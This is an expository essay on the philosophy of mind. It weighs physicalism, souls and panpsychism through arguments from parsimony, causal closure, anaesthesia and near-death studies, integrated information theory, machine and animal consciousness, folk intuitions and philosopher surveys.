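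A third defence is that complex theories outnumber simple ones, so each gets a smaller share of the probability. Huemer counts three theories with one basic kind of thing (physicalism, idealism and neutral monism) but only one with two kinds, which is dualism. This count would favour dualism, but Huemer doesn't claim that it does, because he thinks any way of grouping the theories is arbitrary. Bradley objects that before looking at any evidence, we have to allow for kinds of stuff that nobody now believes in, such as a special biological substance. With four possible kinds, there are four theories with one kind and six with two. If we divide the probability equally between the two groups, each one-kind theory gets 1/8 and each two-kind theory gets 1/12.

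This favours physicalism over souls, but the size of the advantage depends on how many kinds of stuff we can think of. With *n* possible kinds, Bradley's method makes each single-kind theory (*n* − 1)/2 times as probable as each two-kind theory. That ratio is 1.5 for four kinds, 4.5 for ten and 50 for 101. It is hard to believe that souls become less likely whenever somebody thinks of another possible substance. The method also gives panpsychism with one kind of fundamental thing the same prior as physicalism, so it can't decide between them.

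### Closure and correlations as evidence

Huemer thinks the defence from likelihoods doesn't help physicalists either, though it is more promising because it depends on what researchers have found. Whatever correlations neuroscientists discover between brain states and experiences, a dualist can posit laws to match them and a physicalist can posit identities. Neither view predicted which correlations they would find, so the findings don't favour one over the other.

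Bradley replies that physicalism implies causal closure, whereas dualism leaves it open, so finding that closure is false would refute physicalism but not dualism. Suppose a dualist divides her confidence equally between versions of dualism that imply closure and versions that rule it out. The probability of closure is then 1/2 given dualism and 1 given physicalism, so discovering that closure is true would double the odds of physicalism against dualism.

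Huemer anticipated this argument and made two objections. First, if neuroscientists found events that no known physical cause could explain, physicalists could posit an unknown one. Second, nobody has yet explained everything that happens in a brain, so the evidence for closure is incomplete. Bradley answers that physicalists don't need certainty on either point. They need only show that the physical world *appears* closed, and that this appearance is more likely if physicalism is true than if dualism is. That seems right, but how much more likely depends on how hard physiologists have looked for events without physical causes, and on how large an effect a soul would have.

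Bradley makes a similar argument about correlations. Huemer asks whether physicalists could have predicted that pain goes with one kind of brain activity and not another. They could not have, but Bradley says the relevant evidence is that correlations exist at all. A physicalist who identifies each type of experience with a type of brain state has to expect them, whereas a dualist could have accepted a world in which pains came and went regardless of brain activity.

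Most physicalists don't make this identification, because they think an octopus and a human could both be in pain while in very different physical states. They claim only that there can be no difference in experience without some physical difference. Bradley thinks evidence for this weaker claim would also support physicalism. Huemer points out that the claim is almost impossible to test, since no two people are ever in exactly the same physical state. So the strongest version of the argument supports a kind of physicalism that few physicalists now hold. The more popular kind gets weaker support because it rules out less.

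A constitutive panpsychist who thinks that experience is the inner nature of physical causes expects closure just as much as a physicalist does, so apparent closure gives no reason to prefer physicalism to her view. She can also expect experience to vary with the brain, if matter of the same kind always has the same inner nature. Apparent closure does count against emergentist panpsychists, who think that new minds act on the brain, as it does against soul theorists who believe in interaction.

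Zvi Herzig, a reader of Goff's article, raised another problem for panpsychists. If consciousness is everywhere, almost none of it belongs to living things, so it would be a strange coincidence that the only consciousness we have access to belongs to them. Goff replied that consciousness everywhere would include consciousness in living things, but that doesn't address the coincidence. A better answer is that only a complex organism can wonder whether its consciousness is typical, so anyone who asks will be one, whether or not electrons are conscious.

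The apparent causal closure of the physical world counts most against soul theorists who believe that souls and bodies interact, because they expected signs of that interaction. It doesn't count against those who deny that souls affect bodies. In Bradley's argument, apparent closure lowers the probability only of versions of dualism that imply interaction, and the odds between physicalism and epiphenomenalism don't change. The evidence that mental states correlate with brain states counts less against Hasker, who thinks souls depend on the brain, than against Descartes.

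This makes souls without effects look safer than they are. Huemer observes that making a theory more specific so that it fits the data raises its likelihood but lowers its prior. "There are souls" covers many possibilities. "There are souls, they depend on the brain for everything, and they never make a detectable difference to it" covers only a few of them, so its prior is lower. A soul theorist can always adopt a version that fits physiologists' findings, but she can't keep all her earlier confidence in souls. Panpsychists face the same trade-off when they add a bonding relation or a thinning law to deal with the combination problem, and so do physicalists when they choose the identities that fit the latest brain scans.

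### Silence, denial and modesty

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science known for his work on Ockham's razor, thinks no single rule covers all the razor's uses. In his view, simplicity is a reason to believe a theory only when assumptions about the particular case make it one, so he accepts some appeals to simplicity in philosophy and rejects others. In 1981 he argued, and Huemer agrees, that reducing one thing to another is not really a use of the razor, because someone who says pain is a brain state doesn't deny the existence of anything her opponent believes in.

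Physicalism seems simpler than dualism because it counts a pain and a brain state as one state, where dualism counts two. Similarly, astronomers who realised that the evening star was the morning star still believed in both, but as one planet instead of two. They could confirm this by following the planet across the sky, but we have no comparable way to confirm that a pain is a brain state.

Sober also distinguishes a razor of silence from a razor of denial. If brain processes fully explain why the woman at the stove went to the tap, her behaviour gives us no reason to posit a soul, and by the razor of silence we can leave souls out of the explanation. To apply the razor of denial and conclude that she has no soul, we need more. "She has a brain" is at least as probable as "she has a brain and a soul", because the second claim includes the first. But a physicalist says that she has a brain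 and *no* soul. The rules of probability alone don't make that any more probable than a brain with a soul, so the physicalist needs further evidence or a higher prior.

Zanotti (2021), in *Physicalism and the burden of parsimony*, considers whether physicalists could defend parsimony as a kind of modesty. Someone who takes fewer risks in what they believe is less likely to be wrong, and this looks like the most promising reason for philosophers to value simple theories. Zanotti concludes that it doesn't favour physicalism over dualism. One reason to think so is that physicalists take a risk that property dualists avoid. Physicalists posit fewer basic properties, but they also claim that the physical facts make experience inevitable, so that a zombie is impossible.

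Simplicity may still matter in philosophy. Brenner argues that if simplicity is a sign of truth in science, it would be arbitrary to deny that it is also one in metaphysics, since there is no sharp boundary between the two. He knows of no good argument that simplicity is a sign of truth even in science, but suspects that without this assumption we would have to doubt much of what we believe. Arroyo and Morganti (2025), in *Naturalistic Metaphysics and the Parity Thesis*, resist a related inference from confidence in scientific theories to confidence in metaphysical ones. Both positions allow simplicity to count modestly in the philosophy of mind, though better evidence could easily outweigh it.

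### How much parsimony can decide

Simplicity is most useful for comparing versions of the same view, because they are similar enough for us to see what each addition contributes. For example, a brain with a soul that affects nothing explains no more about behaviour than the brain does alone. Similarly, a panpsychist who gives every particle both an experience and an unknown further aspect has to say what role the experience plays.

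Panpsychism has a limited advantage over soul theories in simplicity. It can make do with one kind of fundamental thing, and its constitutive versions fit the apparent causal closure of the physical world better than interacting souls do. But the versions that best explain how a human subject comes to exist add new fundamental subjects or special laws, and so lose much of that advantage. Goff's argument from brains to electrons adds little against soul theorists, because they don't accept its premise that brains are conscious.

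Physicalism is the simplest theory on most counts, and the apparent causal closure of the physical world gives it some support against interacting souls, though none against constitutive panpsychism. But these comparisons assume that the theories account for the same evidence, including the fact that burns hurt. A detective can prefer one burglar to two only if one burglar could have carried the safe. Physicalists and their opponents disagree about whether brain processes alone could account for pain, and we can't settle that by counting what each theory posits.

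## Could any observation tell the views apart?

We can look for an observation that would favour one view over another by asking what each view rules out. Physicalists must deny that a person's experience could continue after everything physical that supports it had stopped. Soul theorists who think that souls move bodies must deny that physical causes account for everything a brain does, and physiologists have found no sign of a gap in the physical causes. But the bare claim that people have souls rules out almost nothing, because a soul might or might not need a brain, see without eyes or survive death. Micropsychists must deny that any electron lacks experience, but nobody knows how an electron without experience would behave differently.

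### Anaesthesia and injury

Drugs and injuries can change every kind of experience and apparently end it, which physicalists think believers in souls should not have expected. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that show how closely brain activity and experience go together. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through a person's skull and record the brain's electrical response. In someone who is awake, the response spreads over the cortex and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. The perturbational complexity index, a score for how varied the response is, is reliably lower in those states.

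If experience consists in brain activity, it must stop when the relevant activity stops. Soul theorists have traditionally replied that the brain is the soul's instrument, so a soul without a working brain is like a pianist with a broken piano, unable to play but unharmed. William James gave a subtler version in *Human Immortality* (1898). A brain might transmit consciousness instead of producing it, as coloured glass lets light through and alters it. Consciousness could then continue after the brain is destroyed, as the light would if the glass broke.

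People who wake from an operation usually report no experience, but if the soul used the brain as a pianist uses a piano, we would expect them to have stayed aware, just as a pianist at a broken piano knows that he is sitting there in silence. A soul theorist can answer that the soul was awake but could not store memories without a working brain. In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave volunteers enough propofol, xenon or ketamine to make them unresponsive. Those who had propofol or xenon reported no experience afterwards and had low complexity scores, while those who had ketamine reported vivid dreams and had high scores. All three drugs stopped the volunteers from responding, so a broken link between soul and muscles can't explain the difference, and the soul theorist has to rely entirely on the claim about memory.

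Brain injuries raise a similar problem for soul theories. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a painter who lost his colour vision after a car accident. If the brain only delivered sensations to the soul, damage to it could explain why the world looked grey to him, but not why he could no longer imagine colours or dream in them. A soul theorist can reply that the soul also needs the brain to imagine and dream. With enough additions like this, the soul would need the brain for everything anyone can observe, and the theory would fit any pattern of damage without predicting a particular one.

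Hasker's emergent dualism fits these findings better, but physicalists and property dualists expect the same effects of anaesthesia, so the findings give no reason to prefer his theory to theirs.

Panpsychists can't simply claim this evidence either. The particles in an anaesthetised brain presumably keep whatever experience they had, so panpsychists have to explain why the person loses hers. If subjects always combine, as Goff once suggested, an anaesthetised brain is still a conscious subject of some kind. Panpsychists who think combination depends on how a brain is organised can expect anaesthesia to work, but that expectation comes from their rule about organisation, and a physicalist could adopt a similar rule.

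### Hidden pictures

Some people who survive a cardiac arrest say they watched the doctors from above. *The veridical Near-Death Experience Scale* calls such perceptions "veridical" when independent observers later confirm them. Physicalists would struggle to explain a confirmed report if the patient could not have overheard or guessed the facts. Researchers have therefore placed targets where a patient could not see them in the ordinary way.

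*AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best controlled test so far, known as AWARE II. At 25 hospital sites, staff brought a tablet and headphones to patients whose hearts had stopped. The tablet displayed an image and the headphones played sounds, while sensors recorded the brain's electrical activity and oxygen levels. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 completed interviews. Eleven of the 28 had memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness, and six of these had a "recalled experience of death", the researchers' term for an authentic near-death experience. One person identified the sound, but nobody identified the image.

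This is weak evidence against the claim that people near death ordinarily see the room from outside their bodies. Only six people had such an experience, and someone who seems to be floating near the ceiling may look at her own body and ignore a tablet. The first AWARE study also had a small sample. It covered 2,060 cardiac arrests, but the researchers could interview only 140 survivors.

The correct answer about the sound is no evidence for a soul, because the sound was played through headphones on the patient's ears. Parnia and colleagues also found electrical activity in the brain consistent with consciousness as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, although the brain's oxygen levels were far below normal. So we can't assume that an experience during a cardiac arrest happened without a working brain. We usually can't tell when the experience happened, because the patient describes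 it only after recovering.

Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, used the same software with 36 surgical patients. Surgeons had cooled the patients to about 20°C to make it safe to stop their circulation for part of the operation. None of the 35 patients interviewed recalled the image or the words. When the researchers asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients named apple, pear and banana, which the headphones had played. The researchers suggest this may be unconscious learning. But these are among the first fruits most people would name, and the study had no comparison group that had heard nothing. Three patients had other memories, including one of a conversation with God, but none of the three had usable brain recordings.

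*Quantum evidence of nonlocal consciousness during clinical death* (Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive result from 142 cardiac arrest survivors in Britain and Spain. Two minutes after a patient's heart stopped, a speaker in the room began playing sounds selected by a quantum computer. Survivors later listened to ten sounds, five of which had been played, and said which they recognised. Guessing should give an average score of 5. When the selections came from entangled states, patients averaged 6.68 for natural sounds and 6.00 for newly composed melodies. When the states were not entangled, the average for melodies was 4.94. The researchers conclude that consciousness may persist during clinical death in a form that depends on quantum effects.

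A patient whose brain was partly working might have heard the sounds from the speaker, so they were not hidden targets. Hearing alone would not explain why entanglement made a difference. But by the time the laptop played the sounds, the computer's selection was an ordinary list, and no known physical process would connect its quantum origin with the patient's memory. Entangled states can also produce patterned selections, and people who guess in similar patterns might then score above 5. The result needs independent replication before it can count as strong evidence.

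Weiler, Pehlivanova and Cozzolino (2026) defend out-of-body perception against these failures in *From laboratory targets to experiential authenticity*. They argue that the usual tests suit these experiences badly, because success may depend on a person's emotional state and skill, and even on the researcher's intention. A dying patient may well have no interest in a tablet. But if researchers can blame every failure on the wrong mood or intention, no result could count against out-of-body perception.

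Neuroscientists also have no agreed explanation of near-death experiences. Jimo Borjigin's group found a burst of high-frequency brain activity in rats after their hearts stopped. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience* recounts an objection from the psychiatrist Bruce Greyson, who pointed out that every rat had the burst but only a minority of patients report the experience. Borjigin answered that patients differ more than laboratory rats do, and that many may forget the experience.

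If patients repeatedly and correctly reported random numbers on a hidden screen that nobody in the building had seen, physicalists would have to find some unknown physical route for the information, and belief in a soul that can see without eyes would look much more reasonable. But Hasker's theory would not have predicted this result, and a cosmopsychist might say that the patients had drawn on the universe's experience.

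### Integrated information theory

Panpsychists rarely offer a way to calculate which things are conscious. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is an exception, although he started from features that he took every experience to have rather than from panpsychism. For example, the concert-goer sees the red curtain and hears the oboe in one experience, and having that experience rules out countless others. Tononi concluded that for a physical system to have matching features, the system as a whole must carry information about its own past and future that its parts, taken separately, do not.

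Take two lamps that can each be on or off, and that change together once a second. In one arrangement, each lamp copies what the other has just done. If the first is on and the second is off, a second later the first will be off and the second on. The present state of the pair therefore picks out one of four possible next states, which is 2 bits of information. But neither lamp's present state gives any information about its own next state. In another arrangement, each lamp copies itself. The pair again carries 2 bits, but now each lamp carries one of them. A simplified measure of integration is the information in the whole minus the information in the parts:

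Lamps that copy each other: 2 − (0 + 0) = 2

Lamps that copy themselves: 2 − (1 + 1) = 0

The full theory also considers past states and every way of dividing a system into parts. A system is conscious if it is more integrated than every other system that overlaps with it. Its amount of consciousness is given by another quantity, Φ (phi), which is the sum of the integrated information in its internal structure. On this theory, the cerebellum contributes little to experience despite its many neurons because its circuits work largely separately.

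Supporters also propose an explanation for the smoothness of the red curtain. In a grid of connected units, any unbroken patch forms a whole that can't be divided without cutting connections. Barrett and colleagues explain that these patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions of a visual scene. This is more than most panpsychists have offered on the structure of experience, but it doesn't explain why that structure should feel like anything.

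The theory implies a form of panpsychism because its formula doesn't mention neurons or life. Barrett and colleagues conclude that conscious regions fill all of space, and that nearly all of them have so little content that supporters call them "ontological dust". Unlike the usual philosophical versions of panpsychism, the theory doesn't allow conscious subjects to overlap. The concert-goer's cortex is conscious as a whole, so none of its particles is a separate subject. This avoids the crowd of subjects in Goff's bonding theory. The theory also identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects, whereas Russellian panpsychists think experience underlies such structures.

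The ban on overlap has the strange consequence that whether a brain is conscious depends partly on what is outside it. If engineers gradually connected the concert-goer's brain to her neighbour's, one subject would replace two once the pair became more integrated than either brain alone, even if the last change inside each head was tiny.

### Testing the theory

The complexity index grew out of this theory, and its success is encouraging. But Barrett and colleagues argue that the index is only a proxy for Φ, much as a country's economic output is a proxy for its standard of living. Φ has no definite value for a brain, because the formulas work only if a system's present state alone determines the odds of its next state, and in the usual models of the brain, earlier states matter too. Nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The evidence from magnetic pulses also fits a weaker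 theory that links integration to consciousness in brains and implies nothing about other matter.

The COGITATE project tested integrated information theory against global neuronal workspace theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025, as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half, and recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

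Supporters of integrated information theory expected the back of the cortex to represent what a person saw, and its areas to stay synchronised, for as long as the picture lasted. The researchers could tell from activity there whether someone was seeing a face or an object and which way a face was turned. Some of this activity lasted as long as the picture, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation. Workspace theorists expected a burst of activity at the front of the cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. In the main analysis, none of 655 electrodes at the front showed both bursts. Activity at the front also carried information about the kind of object but little or none about its orientation.

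These results bear more on where consciousness arises in the brain than on panpsychism. Supporters predicted activity at the back of the cortex because they thought integration was probably highest there. They could change their minds about the location and keep the mathematics, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge.

In 2025 a large group of researchers, writing as "IIT-Concerned", argued that integrated information theory was unscientific. They objected to its panpsychism and said that experiments had not tested its central claims. Barrett and colleagues, who defend the theory in part, reply that every account of consciousness looks implausible on close inspection, including the view that wholly unconscious matter produces experience. That fairly answers the objection to panpsychism, since a strange consequence does not make a theory unscientific. The complaint about testing is stronger,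 because Barrett and colleagues themselves say that the theory's central quantity has no definite value for real systems.

Barrett and colleagues also answer a well-known objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that a large enough grid of inactive logic gates would have a higher Φ than any brain. They say the grid would experience only empty, unchanging space, so a high Φ need not mean a rich mental life. Their answer still implies that the inactive grid would be conscious.

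Even if somebody repaired the definition and Φ then matched people's reports perfectly in waking, dreaming and anaesthesia, panpsychism would not follow. A property dualist could treat the formula as a law connecting brains with experiences. Hasker could say that a brain produces a soul once its Φ is high enough, and a physicalist could say that experience consists in integration. All the evidence would come from human brains, so applying the formula to a stone or an electron would be an extrapolation. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the simplest cases "proto-consciousness" to reassure people who dislike panpsychism. That change would bring the theory close to panprotopsychism without altering any prediction about brains.

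### Animals, plants and machines

The views might still differ over which creatures are conscious, but the differences are smaller than their names suggest.

| View | Animals | Plants | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Those with the right organisation or biology | Only if a nervous system is unnecessary | Possible if organisation is enough, but not if consciousness requires living tissue |
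| Soul theory | From humans only to every creature that feels | Usually not | Possible if a machine can have a soul |
| Micropsychism | Their particles are conscious, and whole animals are if the particles combine | The same question about combination | The same question about combination |
| Integrated information theory | Those with a highly integrated brain | Perhaps only small parts | Depends on the hardware, not the program |

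The micropsychist claim that consciousness is everywhere doesn't settle whether an oak tree feels anything. Soul theorists also disagree about which beings have souls. Descartes denied souls to animals, while Nida-Rümelin's reasons for believing in souls apply to anything that can feel warmth. Belief in souls doesn't rule out conscious machines either. Cutter argues in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* that if humans have souls and engineers build machines with general intelligence, we should take seriously the idea that some of those machines will have souls too. One of his reasons is that any physical system organised so that a soul could work with it may have one.

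In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) try to assess whether machines are conscious without first deciding what consciousness is. They assume only that experience goes with some discoverable feature of a system's organisation, and ask which level of organisation matters, from outward behaviour to a living body's relation to its surroundings. A soul theorist can accept this assumption if souls go with certain kinds of organisation, but not if God assigns them on grounds that nobody can discover. Chandaria and colleagues give illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious, ranging from below 0.01 to about 0.8 depending on which level matters and how one reads the evidence. They present this range to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate.

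In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) defend a form of idealism on which only a living, self-maintaining body can be a subject of experience, which rules out present kinds of machine. They accept that observations alone don't decide between such views. They also count an organism as conscious in dreamless sleep, so part of their disagreement with other philosophers is about what "conscious" means.

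Nobody can yet check these implications, because every test of consciousness starts from people who can say what they experienced. In a 2016 study, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues extended such a test to patients with severe brain injuries. They first measured the complexity index in 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious, and found a score that separated conscious from unconscious states. Nine of the 43 patients who showed no outward sign of consciousness scored above it. Those nine may well have been conscious, since they had human brains that responded as conscious ones do.

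That reasoning weakens as the subject becomes less like the people who supplied the reports. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, which have a cortex but can't describe what they see. An octopus has a very different brain, and a plant has none. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth say that a key development still to come is a test that would cover animals and machines. A language model can produce reports, but it learned to from human writing, so it might describe a burning pain fluently whether or not it had ever felt one.

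## How likely is each view when consciousness is not understood?

No experiment has decided between physicalism, souls and panpsychism, so the probability someone gives each view depends heavily on the probability she started with. She can use Bayes's rule to revise a starting probability, but not to choose one. Dividing the probability equally among the views doesn't help much, because the result depends on how she lists them. If the list is physicalism, souls and panpsychism, souls get a third. If she replaces "physicalism" with three of its versions, souls get a fifth, although she has learned nothing about souls.

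Most people start judging how likely a view is by how absurd it sounds, how naturally it comes to them, or how many experts accept it. These are evidence only if they are connected to whether the view is true. For example, the feeling that electrons can't be conscious counts against panpsychism only to the extent that we would be less likely to have that feeling if electrons were conscious.

### The incredulous stare

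Many people find the idea of conscious electrons so absurd that they see no need to argue against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reaction "the incredulous stare". Panpsychists can reply that the claims that humans share ancestors with apes and that time slows down for fast travellers also sounded absurd. But people accept those claims because of observations, and nobody has observed an electron's experience. The encyclopedia answers that panpsychists start from the existence of human consciousness, which is more certain than any experimental result. That may be so, but soul theorists and most physicalists start from the same fact, so panpsychists still have to show that their view explains consciousness best.

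Goff's comparison with special relativity gives panpsychists a better precedent. Lorentz's rival theory fitted common sense better because it kept absolute time, but physicists still chose Einstein's simpler theory. So scientists can come to accept a strange theory without any new experiment. However, Einstein simplified physics by removing absolute time, which was undetectable, while panpsychists add undetectable consciousness to particles. This counts as an addition unless particles must have an inner nature anyway.

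Zach Blaesi turns incredulity about panpsychism into an argument by applying panpsychists' reasoning to ethics. Suppose someone is dissatisfied with every account of what makes it wrong to torture children for fun. By the same reasoning, she could conclude that particles have basic moral properties, which together make up the wrongness of torture. Blaesi expects readers to find this "panmoralism" absurd and to reject panpsychism too. A panpsychist can answer that we know what pain is by feeling it, but don't know wrongness in any comparable way. Still, the parody shows that failing to explain a property of large things is, by itself, a weak reason to attribute that property to small ones.

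The feeling that panpsychism is absurd deserves little weight. People learn to recognise minds from the behaviour of humans and animals, such as crying out, looking around and running away. An electron with a faint experience would presumably behave exactly like an electron without one, so people could not have learned to tell the difference. Discounting the feeling removes an objection to panpsychism but gives no reason to believe it.

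### Every developed theory is strange

In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that every detailed theory of how the mind relates to the physical world is "crazy". He calls a view "bizarre" if most people without special training confidently believe it is false, and "crazy" if it is bizarre and the evidence doesn't compel us to accept it. Relativity is bizarre but not crazy, because the evidence does compel us to accept it. If he is right, conflict with common sense doesn't put panpsychism at a disadvantage, since its rivals conflict with common sense too.

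Physicalism sounds less sensible once its defenders say what pain is. If pain is a particular kind of brain state, a Martian that runs on hydraulics could not feel any, even if it screamed. If pain is whatever state has the usual causes and effects of pain, a huge network of beer cans and wire, powered by windmills, could be in pain. David Lewis proposed as a compromise that pain is whatever state normally has those causes and effects in a creature's own population. Schwitzgebel points out that a tyrant with a headache could then get rid of it without changing anything in his own head. He could kill everyone in whom his brain state plays the role of pain and spare a minority in whom it plays the role of a tickle.

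Soul theorists have to say which creatures have souls, and Schwitzgebel's later book *The Weirdness of the World* goes through their options. If only humans have souls, and souls are what feel, then no dog has ever been in pain. If everything has a soul, so does a lone hydrogen atom. A sharp line somewhere between the two might include toads and exclude frogs, while a gradual boundary would mean some animals half-have a soul. Even Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher famous for defending common sense, attributed immaterial souls to vegetables. He also believed that physical objects could not move, or even hold together, unless something immaterial acted on them.

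Schwitzgebel finds idealism bizarre on its face, and he thinks philosophers who combine or reject the usual options end up with bizarre views too. For example, Chalmers was tentatively sympathetic in the 1990s to the idea that even thermostats have some trace of experience. Schwitzgebel attributes this to common sense being inconsistent about the mind, so that no consistent theory can respect all of it. In a reply to an earlier version of this argument, the writer at Conscious Entities (2012) is more hopeful. He expects the right theory, when it comes, to make one of the crazy-looking views seem less crazy. But he admits that it might turn out like quantum mechanics, which works very well and never quite makes sense to anyone.

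If Schwitzgebel is right, nobody can dismiss panpsychism merely because it is strange. But he doesn't show, or claim to show, that all the views are equally strange. Someone could reasonably think it takes more evidence to believe in conscious electrons than in a Martian without pain.

Schwitzgebel gives three reasons to think the evidence doesn't compel us to accept any of these views. First, experts disagree, and no one has mastered all the arguments that persuade the others. He asks readers to imagine defending their favourite theory for six hours in a seminar room against Chalmers, Dennett, Kripke, Kant, Hume and several others. Anyone who doesn't expect to win should doubt that their case is compelling. Second, there is no good method for settling the matter. No instrument detects consciousness, and simplicity alone would favour solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. Third,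 physicists don't yet understand the universe as a whole, so nobody can be sure how minds fit into it.

The argument about the universe is the weakest of these. Schwitzgebel mentions, for example, that something immaterial might have set the constants of physics. That would refute the claim that everything is physical, but human minds might still be physical. The point about method is stronger, because each test of these theories so far has depended on assumptions that some of their defenders reject.

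Schwitzgebel concludes that probably none of the four broad families (materialism, dualism, idealism, and views that combine or reject these) deserves a confidence much above 50 per cent, and that no moderately specific version deserves even that. He doesn't calculate this limit, and he applies it even to materialism, the view he favours. He still thinks some views are better than others. For example, the theory that people have souls for exactly seventeen minutes on their eighteenth birthday deserves a probability very close to zero.

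### Are people natural dualists?

Many people find souls less strange than conscious electrons. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in 2004 that humans are "natural Cartesians", which would explain why. In his view, we evolved separate ways of thinking about physical objects and minds, so even young children take a person to be something separate from a body.

Hodge (2008) replies in *Descartes' Mistake* that people don't treat the dead as Bloom's theory predicts. If mourners saw a corpse as merely something the person used to occupy, we would expect them to discard it. Instead, many cultures have preserved bodies and buried them with food, horses and even slaves, none of which would be any use to a disembodied mind. The dead in myths are usually visible and recognisable, and in the *Odyssey* they have to drink blood before they can speak. Hodge also finds a contradiction in Bloom's account.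 Bloom says that ghost stories spread because immaterial people violate our ordinary expectations, but immaterial people shouldn't violate the expectations of a natural dualist.

This evidence counts against Descartes's kind of soul more than against souls in general. The Jain soul, for example, fills its body like lamplight and is much closer to the ghosts in these stories. Funerals are also ambiguous evidence, since mourners may care for a body out of love for the person who has gone.

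Studies of children provide more direct evidence. Shtulman (2022), in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, reports that young children are as likely to think that God eats and grows as that God thinks and talks. Their idea of God becomes more abstract as they get older, the opposite of what we would expect if they began with the idea of a pure mind. Adults differ by culture. In one study, Finnish adults attributed 22 per cent of the bodily properties on a list to God, Americans 35 per cent, and Hindus in India 60 per cent.

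Even adults who believe in a bodiless God seem to keep the older idea. In timed tests, they judge the statement that God can occupy the space inside a boulder more slowly and less accurately than the same statement about a church. Shtulman and Michael Barlev concluded in 2021 that people have to learn dualism from their culture.

Beliefs about death vary too. In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues questioned people in six populations. They found that people thought knowledge and desires were more likely than bodily states to continue after death, a pattern that supporters of natural dualism cite. But according to Shtulman, the Shuar of Ecuador and people in a community in Ukraine tended to say that everything stops at death.

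Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, thinks both sides are partly right. In the Cognitive Science Society's *How to tell a dualist?*, she asked people which of someone's traits would appear in an exact replica of that person's body, and which would survive death. They thought the replica was less likely to know good from bad than to see or be angry, but that knowing good from bad was no less likely than the other two to survive death. We would expect these answers if they thought of thoughts as separate from the body. But they also expected traits that seem innate to survive death better than learned ones, and people usually locate innate traits in the body. Berent concludes that dualism is one tendency competing with others.

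Surveys about consciousness itself also give mixed results. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) asked people the same questions about consciousness and digestion. Most answers treated digestion as physical, but opinions about consciousness were divided. People who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to call consciousness non-physical.

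Even if these studies had found that everyone is a natural dualist, that would be poor evidence for souls. On Bloom's account, dualism comes naturally because we think about bodies and minds in separate ways, and we would do so whether or not souls existed. On Shtulman's account, people believe in souls because others taught them to. A soul theorist can't use the belief as evidence unless souls had some part in producing it, though neither explanation makes the belief false.

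### Would we have these intuitions anyway?

Philosophers can ask the same question about the feeling that no physical process could amount to pain. Chalmers called the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem the "meta-problem" of consciousness. Unlike the hard problem, it is about behaviour, such as saying that pain can't be physical, so neuroscientists and psychologists should be able to solve it by ordinary methods. A solution might seem to undermine the intuitions behind most arguments against physicalism:

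1. A complete explanation of why we have our beliefs about consciousness need not mention consciousness.
2. If so, it would be a coincidence if those beliefs were true.
3. We should not trust beliefs that could be true only by coincidence.
4. So we should not trust our beliefs about consciousness.

Illusionists welcome this argument, while Chalmers, who is convinced that consciousness is real, looks for ways to resist it. Soul theorists who think that soul and body interact, many physicalists and Russellian panpsychists can all reject the first step, because they think that pain helps to cause what people say about it. The argument most threatens the view that experiences cause nothing. Those who hold that view have to say that we know our pains directly, in a way that doesn't depend on what caused our beliefs about them.

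The argument is more convincing against some beliefs than others. "My hand hurts" and "no brain process could be this pain" are both beliefs about consciousness, but the second is a theory. A physicalist can explain the second as a product of how brains represent their own states and still trust the first.

The more likely a purely physical brain would be to find consciousness mysterious, the weaker that feeling is as evidence against physicalism. Suppose, for illustration, that people would have the feeling with a probability of 0.9 if dualism were true. If the probability under physicalism is 0.1, the feeling multiplies the odds of dualism against physicalism by nine. If it is 0.8, the odds hardly change. So a good solution to the meta-problem, the problem of explaining why people find consciousness mysterious, would weaken the case against physicalism even if it did not explain pain.

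Nobody has such a solution yet, and there is some doubt about what it should explain. SelfAwarePatterns' *Regular people* summarises a study in which most people saw no problem with reducing pain to physical processes until the researchers prompted them, and many still saw none afterwards. If that is typical, the sense of mystery is more like a conclusion some people reach by thinking about consciousness in a certain way than a visual illusion that affects everyone. Illusionists then have to explain why that way of thinking goes wrong, and their opponents have to explain why so many people miss something supposedly obvious.

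### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers completed. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. About a thousand philosophers answered the questions on consciousness, the hard problem and particles. Some respondents endorsed more than one answer.

| Question | Answers |
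|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Is there a hard problem? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 7.9% |
| Personal identity | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9%, other 26.6% |
| Are some particles conscious? | Yes 2.0%, no 89.1% |

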